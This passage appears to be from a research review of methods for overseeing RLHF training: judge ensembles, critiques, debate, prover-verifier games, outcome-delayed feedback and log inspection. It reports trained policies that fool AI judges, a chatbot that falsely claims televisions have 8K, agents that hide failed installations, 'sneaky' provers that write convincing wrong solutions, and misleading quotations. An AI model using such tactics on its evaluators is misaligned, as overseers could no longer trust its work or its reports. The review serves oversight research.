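Zhou trained a policy against three judges from different families, requiring them to agree, and the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Requiring agreement had pushed the policy towards mistakes that were more widely convincing.

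Averaging the judges' scores has a similar limit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula from survey statistics. If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, then their average is only as reliable as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

judges with unrelated errors. With a correlation of 0.5, four judges count as 1.6 and a hundred count as 1.98. No number of judges can count as more than two.

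Selecting answers for high scores makes the remaining error matter more. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors in the average score are normally distributed with variance $v$, the best-scoring of $K$ answers is overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any offset common to all answers to that prompt. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of one point, the limit for the best-scoring of 32 answers is 2.6 points with one judge, 2.1 with four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.3 with four judges whose errors are uncorrelated.

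Disagreement between judges does not reveal their shared errors. If four judges all score an answer 2 points too high, they agree perfectly, but their average is also 2 points too high. If their errors are instead +2, +1, −1 and −2 points, they disagree widely, but their average is exactly right. Developers can detect a shared error only with outside evidence of quality, as with a bias that human raters share.

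In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab reported that four reward models from three families counted as only about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.56 between their errors. The true number may be higher, because the researchers measured each model's errors against the scores of another reward model, and they prove that any noise in those scores looks like an error that all the judges share. They also cite a 2026 study by Kohli, in which nine leading AI judges from seven families amounted to about two independent votes.

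The extra judges helped a little. In another test, a small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Averaging the scores of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The average also overrated the selected answers by clearly less. But it picked a correct answer on only 10% of the problems, while about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average.

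### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Developers usually choose a judge by how often its verdicts match people's. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, show that this can reveal little about a judge. They started with comparisons that human experts had made and explained, and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points. Nineteen language models then judged the same pairs, giving five reasons for each verdict. Another model counted how many of the experts' points appeared among those reasons.

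In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The expert preferred the second response, mainly because the first broke the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the same response. The larger model, o3, made three of the expert's four points, including the one about the broken limit. o3-mini made none of them, and instead praised the second response for its emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters".

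On this pair, both judges would have given the same reward. In training, however, a policy could satisfy a judge like o3-mini by adding the heading and ignoring the limit.

Even the best models made only about 40% of the points that the experts made. Training a reward model on verdicts alone made it better at predicting the verdicts but reduced the share of the experts' points it made from 25% to 21%. Its reasons also became less useful, with the share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rising from 18% to 62%. When the researchers multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the experts' reasons, the share of the experts' points that the model made rose to 37%.

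They then trained a policy with each reward model. On a creative-writing benchmark, the policy trained with the second reward model scored 69%, compared with 62% for the other. On a set of difficult general prompts, the scores were 21% and 19%, with overlapping margins of error.

A judge's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, since a model can decide first and justify the decision afterwards. Rewarding a judge for matching the experts' reasons also passes on their oversights, because the judge gets no credit for noticing a false claim that the experts missed.

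### From AI judges to human raters

Zhou and Wang did not show the accepted answers to people, and Afrin and Shihab had no human evaluation, so their results cannot establish how often a person would make the same mistakes. Anyone who added up Randy's, Peter's and Quincy's pictures would reject the answer of 31, but hurried raters might trust the neat working and skip the sum. Only an experiment with people, like the one by Wen and colleagues, could show how many raters would do this.

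The studies show that a judge can fail even when it has the relevant knowledge. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems, yet it accepted most of the wrong answers it read. A person who could solve a problem might likewise be persuaded by a fluent but wrong solution. Researchers could test this by having some raters write down their own answer before they see the policy's. This would take more of the raters' time, which developers hoped to save by using AI judges, and would not help with questions the raters cannot answer themselves.

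## Ways to inform the rater, and what they achieve

A rater who cannot answer a question alone may still be able to judge an answer with the right help. Developers can point out possible mistakes, present an opposing argument, make the working easier to follow, show the answer's consequences, or record more of what the system did. Which kind of help works depends on what the rater lacks.

Help that works on ordinary outputs may fail on outputs from a trained policy. Suppose that before optimisation, 90% of a policy's answers are right, 9.5% contain mistakes that raters reliably find with help, and 0.5% contain mistakes that they still miss. The help then exposes 95% of the wrong answers. But if the undetected ones look slightly better than right answers and score half a point higher, they win 62% of comparisons with right answers, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy gives them about 45%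 of the time. A convincing test would therefore optimise a policy against the assisted raters and have someone with better information check the results, but most studies have used easier tests.

### Critiques

The simplest way to help a rater who lacks time or knowledge is to list possible mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model on human-written critiques of short summaries. One person pointed out that a summary set a story in a "medieval kingdom" when it took place in a video game.

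In the main experiment, labellers looked for faults in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Some summaries contained a flaw that a person had planted and tried to hide. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote the summaries judged about the same share of the labellers' critiques valid in both conditions (71% and 73%), so labellers were not simply accepting every complaint. With help, labellers also found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The help hardly changed how long they took.

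Planted flaws are a harder test than ordinary mistakes, and labellers still missed more than half of them. But no policy had learned to produce flaws that the critiques missed. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues say they do not know whether this would still hold if models were trained with reinforcement learning to write both the answers and the critiques. They also found signs that a model can rate an answer as flawed without being able to explain the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close this gap.

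*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI later trained to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their ratings, and used PPO to train the critic against it. Because the contractors had inserted the bugs themselves, they knew of at least one real mistake that a good critique should mention.

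When code contained naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human reviews in 63% of cases. The human reviewers caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the critic, despite having a median of five years' experience with Python and spending a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the human reviews being shorter, but also to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries.

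The critic also found mistakes in ChatGPT's training data, which was mostly not code. When it reported a problem in an answer that one contractor had rated "flawless", contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference reflects both the help from critiques and the selection of answers, because the first group included only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

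Critics also report bugs that do not exist. To see when this outweighs the benefit, let $A$ be the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that raters accept without help, and $f$ their false positive rate. If a critique exposes a mistake they would have missed with probability $d$, and talks them out of accepting a right answer with probability $h$, the share of wrong verdicts changes by

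$$A\,t\,h - (1-A)\,f\,d.$$

Suppose 90% of answers are right, raters accept 90% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, and critiques expose 60% of the mistakes raters would have missed. The critiques then cause more rating errors than they prevent once $h$ exceeds 3.7%. A critic used on mostly correct work therefore needs a very low rate of persuasive false alarms. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

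McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted ratings. They call such training the ideal evaluation but found it too expensive. They also warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels. Better ratings also affect the policy only through the reward model. If the reward model receives only a prompt and an answer, it must learn to recognise mistakes without the help that raters had in finding them.

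### Debate

A debate gives the rater two opposing views of an answer, instead of the single view a critic gives. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of a language model read the story, and each had to defend a different answer. In each of three rounds, both wrote an argument of up to 150 words after seeing the previous rounds. A program marked every quotation that matched the story exactly. The judge could not see the story and chose an answer from the transcript.

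For comparison, the researchers tested "consultancy", in which a judge can question a single model that defends one answer. In half of the cases, the model defends the wrong answer.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who could read the stories had answered 89% of the dataset's hard questions correctly. Khan and colleagues selected clearer questions and expect such readers to do better on them.

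The debaters' arguments were optimised, though only lightly. For each one, a language model without access to the story picked the most persuasive of 16 versions. With language models as judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. They rated each debater on the Elo scale used in chess, separately for arguing the right answer ($E_{\text{right}}$) and the wrong one ($E_{\text{wrong}}$). When two copies of the same debater meet, the formula predicts that the right answer wins with probability

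$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_{\text{right}}-E_{\text{wrong}})/400}}.$$

If debaters arguing for the correct answer have a 200-point Elo advantage, the judge picks that answer 76% of the time. Making debaters more persuasive therefore improves the judge's accuracy only if it also increases this advantage. Accuracy rose in debates because the advantage grew, but it fell in consultancy, where selecting for persuasion helped wrong answers more than correct ones. An ordinary RLHF policy is more like the consultant, since nobody answers its arguments.

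This is some of the best evidence that a remedy can withstand optimisation, but it comes from selecting arguments rather than training a policy. Khan and colleagues did not vary the strength of selection with human judges. The debaters' only advantage in knowledge was that they had read the story, and the judges could trust the marked quotations. Without those quotations, they point out, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. When people chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest side had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

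Later results are more mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges with existing beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, people judged 70.1% of factual claims correctly, and language models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% correctly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% ($p = 0.028$). On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. The weaker AI judges did not improve. Khan and colleagues' AI judges lacked the story but were otherwise about as capable as the debaters, which may be why debate helped the judges.

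*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a way of labelling rewards, which is closer to how developers would use it. The paper also cites a 2025 study of four oversight games. In that study, debate worked best of the four for a given difference in skill, but all four became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger.

Reading a whole debate may be too hard when the disputed work is very long. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project, which even an expert would struggle to judge directly. In the original 2018 proposal for debate, the judge checks only one part of the work. If a project has 1,000 steps and the debaters halve the disputed part each round, a single step is left after ten rounds. The method works only if the honest debater can tell which half contains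 the mistake.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial persuasion demands too much of judges. It proposes that two models instead work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler claim that a weaker judge can verify. But if both models make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to resolve.

### Working that a weaker model can check

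Developers can also train the policy to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, showed why this might be necessary. They trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

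The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 verdicts, including those on their other models. People judged solutions from later in training more slowly and less accurately. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Accuracy declined most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. A reward that ignores readability may also explain why the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment became harder to read.

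To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models in alternation. The large one, the prover, writes solutions. The small one, the verifier, estimates whether they are right, and in the main experiment it had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns from right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds to score the right ones higher.
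2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and PPO trains it to write convincing right solutions in the first role and convincing wrong ones in the second.

Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for other solutions to the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0.\end{cases}$$

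The next verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions that fooled the last one. The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write, including those optimised to fool it.

After several rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they judged the untrained model's. The prover kept about half of the improvement that training for correctness alone had produced. The researchers call the lost half a "legibility tax".

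They tested the verifiers against optimisation by training new sneaky provers to attack them. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack after the first round, for as long as the attacks lasted. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable until the fifth round. Much smaller verifiers made training unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

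The evidence about people is weaker, because no prover was trained against human verdicts. Sneaky solutions did become subtler. One from the fourth round works out what two flatmates each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, when a \$50 gallon of paint covers 400. It gives $1{,}150/400$ as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, or \$100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need three gallons, or \$75 each. In a pilot study, ten people became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness may explain the drop.

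The method also needs problems with known answers. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, as RLHF does, the prover's accuracy was below 20% by the end of each round, although it generally took longer to fall that far in later rounds. Where nobody knows the answers, developers would have to hope that a habit of clear working carries over from problems with known answers.

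*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using two models to avoid the loss of accuracy. A solver is trained only for correctness, and a translator rewrites its rough working as a clear solution with the same reasoning and answer. A sneaky translator, trained to make wrong answers convincing, supplies hard cases for the verifier.

### Feedback after the outcome

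Showing the working clearly does not help a rater who has to guess what will happen if someone follows the advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating until after a simulated outcome. A user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, such as buying a television. A language model then simulates the result, for instance whether the television has the features the user wanted. The evaluator sees this result before rating the conversation.

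The difference is easiest to see in the two values that the ratings estimate. Let $U$ be the user's eventual benefit, $s$ the true state of the world, such as what the product can do, and $y$ what the chatbot told the user. Then, in simplified form,

$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid y)}[U], \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U].$$

An evaluator who rates before the outcome relies on a belief $b$ that the chatbot's words can influence, so false promises raise the rating. For a rating given afterwards, the simulation draws the state from $P$, which does not depend on those words. The chatbot can still affect the benefit by changing the user's decision.

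Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, while the user had to ask about the features. The user scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a user who paid \$800 when a \$600 product would have done scored 0.75. Llama-3.1-70B served as both the evaluator and the simulator, and supplied 11,000 comparisons for each task.

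Training on immediate feedback raised user satisfaction but lowered the true benefit until it was negative. In one conversation, the trained chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on feedback given after the outcome raised both benefit and satisfaction, and the chatbot said that no available model had 8K. The same pattern appeared in restaurant recommendations and course advice. In a separate study with real users, chatbots trained on the delayed feedback improved both the users' outcomes and their satisfaction.

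Unlike the studies of critiques, this one optimised policies against the better-informed evaluator and then measured the true reward. Its main weakness is that the evaluator was a language model. The shop was also simple, since a table of features determined every outcome. Simulating the effects of medical or business advice would be much harder.

Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the chatbot's words do not affect those mistakes. Their method removes the reward for raising false hopes. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that a certain diet pill works, recommending the pill still earns a high rating. The method therefore replaces the user's mistakes about consequences with the simulator's, and the chatbot can learn to exploit those too.

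### Logs, sensors and verified quotations

When raters lack an observation, the direct remedy is to give it to them. OpenAI did this for the simulated robot hand by adding lines that showed depth. The clearest case of more information improving the result of optimisation is Chandna and colleagues' rerun, in which the policy and the reward model could both read the full stories.

Developers often cannot inspect everything, but inspecting a random sample may be enough. Take Lang and colleagues' agent, which can hide a failed installation, with a rater who thinks a silent log equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt. A visible failure is worth −4 points, a hidden one −5, and the rater values a silent log at −2. If developers inspect a silent log with probability $q$ and then rate it at its true value, a hidden failure earns on average

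$$-5q - 2(1-q) = -2 - 3q,$$

which is worse than a visible failure only if $q$ is above two thirds. If the extra penalty for concealment is 3 points instead of 1, inspecting a quarter of the silent logs is enough. This assumes that the agent can neither predict the inspections nor alter what they find. A sensor that the policy can tamper with gives it one more thing to exploit.

Quotations are another kind of record. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a system that answers questions with evidence from documents it retrieves. The software restricts each quotation to text that appears word for word in the document, so a rater can check one short passage instead of a whole web page. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) instead trains models to quote more from their pretraining data, including Wikipedia, and reports that their answers became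 more truthful.

Exact matching would have exposed the invented quotation about open-access journals, but it does not expose a real quotation taken out of context. If a report states, "It would be wrong to conclude that the treatment works," then the quotation "the treatment works" is an exact match. Wen and colleagues' trained policy already selected real fragments that seemed to support wrong answers, so optimisation would probably favour this tactic once invented quotations stopped working. Showing the rater the surrounding text helps, and so does letting an opponent quote the rest of the sentence.

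### When the helper misleads

A critic or debater can also mislead the rater. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how well language models persuaded people of true and false claims. Both were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their initial answer. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but only about 12% of initial answers were both confident and right. People were at least 90% confident in 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those were wrong. Arguing for the truth also helped the models less than it helped human persuaders.

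People may also use help badly even when it is honest. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study in which two groups checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching online, and one group also received research guidance from GPT-4. It treats people's tendency to seek support for what they already believe as an obstacle to such methods, and concludes that useful help is hard to provide when a system is usually right. Part of the difficulty is that if 90% of answers are right, a rater who accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so help has to improve on a high starting point. Khan and colleagues avoided this by making each answer equally likely to be right.

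The usual reply is that a specific criticism is easier to check than the whole answer. A programmer may need an hour to find a bug but only a minute to confirm it once someone points to the line. Checking criticisms protects raters against false alarms better than against omissions, because a critic that fails to mention a flaw gives them nothing to check. Debate offers some protection against omissions, since an opponent can win by pointing out the flaw. The persuasion experiments do not test this, because no opponent answered the models' arguments.

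Developers can also test the helper on mistakes they plant, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT. But planted bugs differ from a model's natural errors, and both may differ from the errors that survive training against the helper. Developers would have to plant new mistakes that resemble the current policy's errors, for the same reason that reward models need fresh labels.

### Experts and more time

The alternative to all these methods is to pay more knowledgeable people and give them more time. Khan and colleagues' study took over 1,000 hours of annotators' time for 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each. Reading a typical QuALITY passage takes about 15 minutes, and one reading is enough for every question about it. Letting people read the passage would therefore take about the same time or less. Debate is more useful where reading everything would take weeks, but researchers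 have less evidence from such cases because the right answers are harder to establish.

Expert review of code is slow. At 50 minutes each, reviewing one output for each of the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data would take 27,500 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 15 people. CriticGPT's results suggest that the reviewers would still miss many bugs unless they were better than OpenAI's usual contractors. Expertise would not have helped raters judge the robot hand.

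Experts need far less time to measure rater error than to supply all the training labels. If they check 400 randomly chosen outputs that ordinary raters accepted, they can estimate the share that are wrong with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. At 50 minutes per output, this takes about 330 hours. Experts' mistakes are also less likely to match those of a critic or debater built from the same model as the policy.

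If users need to understand an answer, experts have to rate its explanation as well as its correctness. Wen and colleagues' control run rewarded the answers that untimed readers had chosen, and this limited the rise in false positives. But Kirchner and colleagues' first experiment shows that rewarding answers only for being correct can make the working harder for other people to check.

Developers could combine the two approaches by sending experts only the cases that assisted raters find difficult. In one version of Khan and colleagues' debates, judges were at least 75% confident about 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. If perfect experts decided the rest, overall accuracy would be about 96%, for roughly a third of the cost of having experts judge everything. The other 4% would be confident mistakes that no expert sees. A policy trained on these labels could learn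 to cause more of these mistakes, so developers would also need to send experts a random sample of the confident verdicts.
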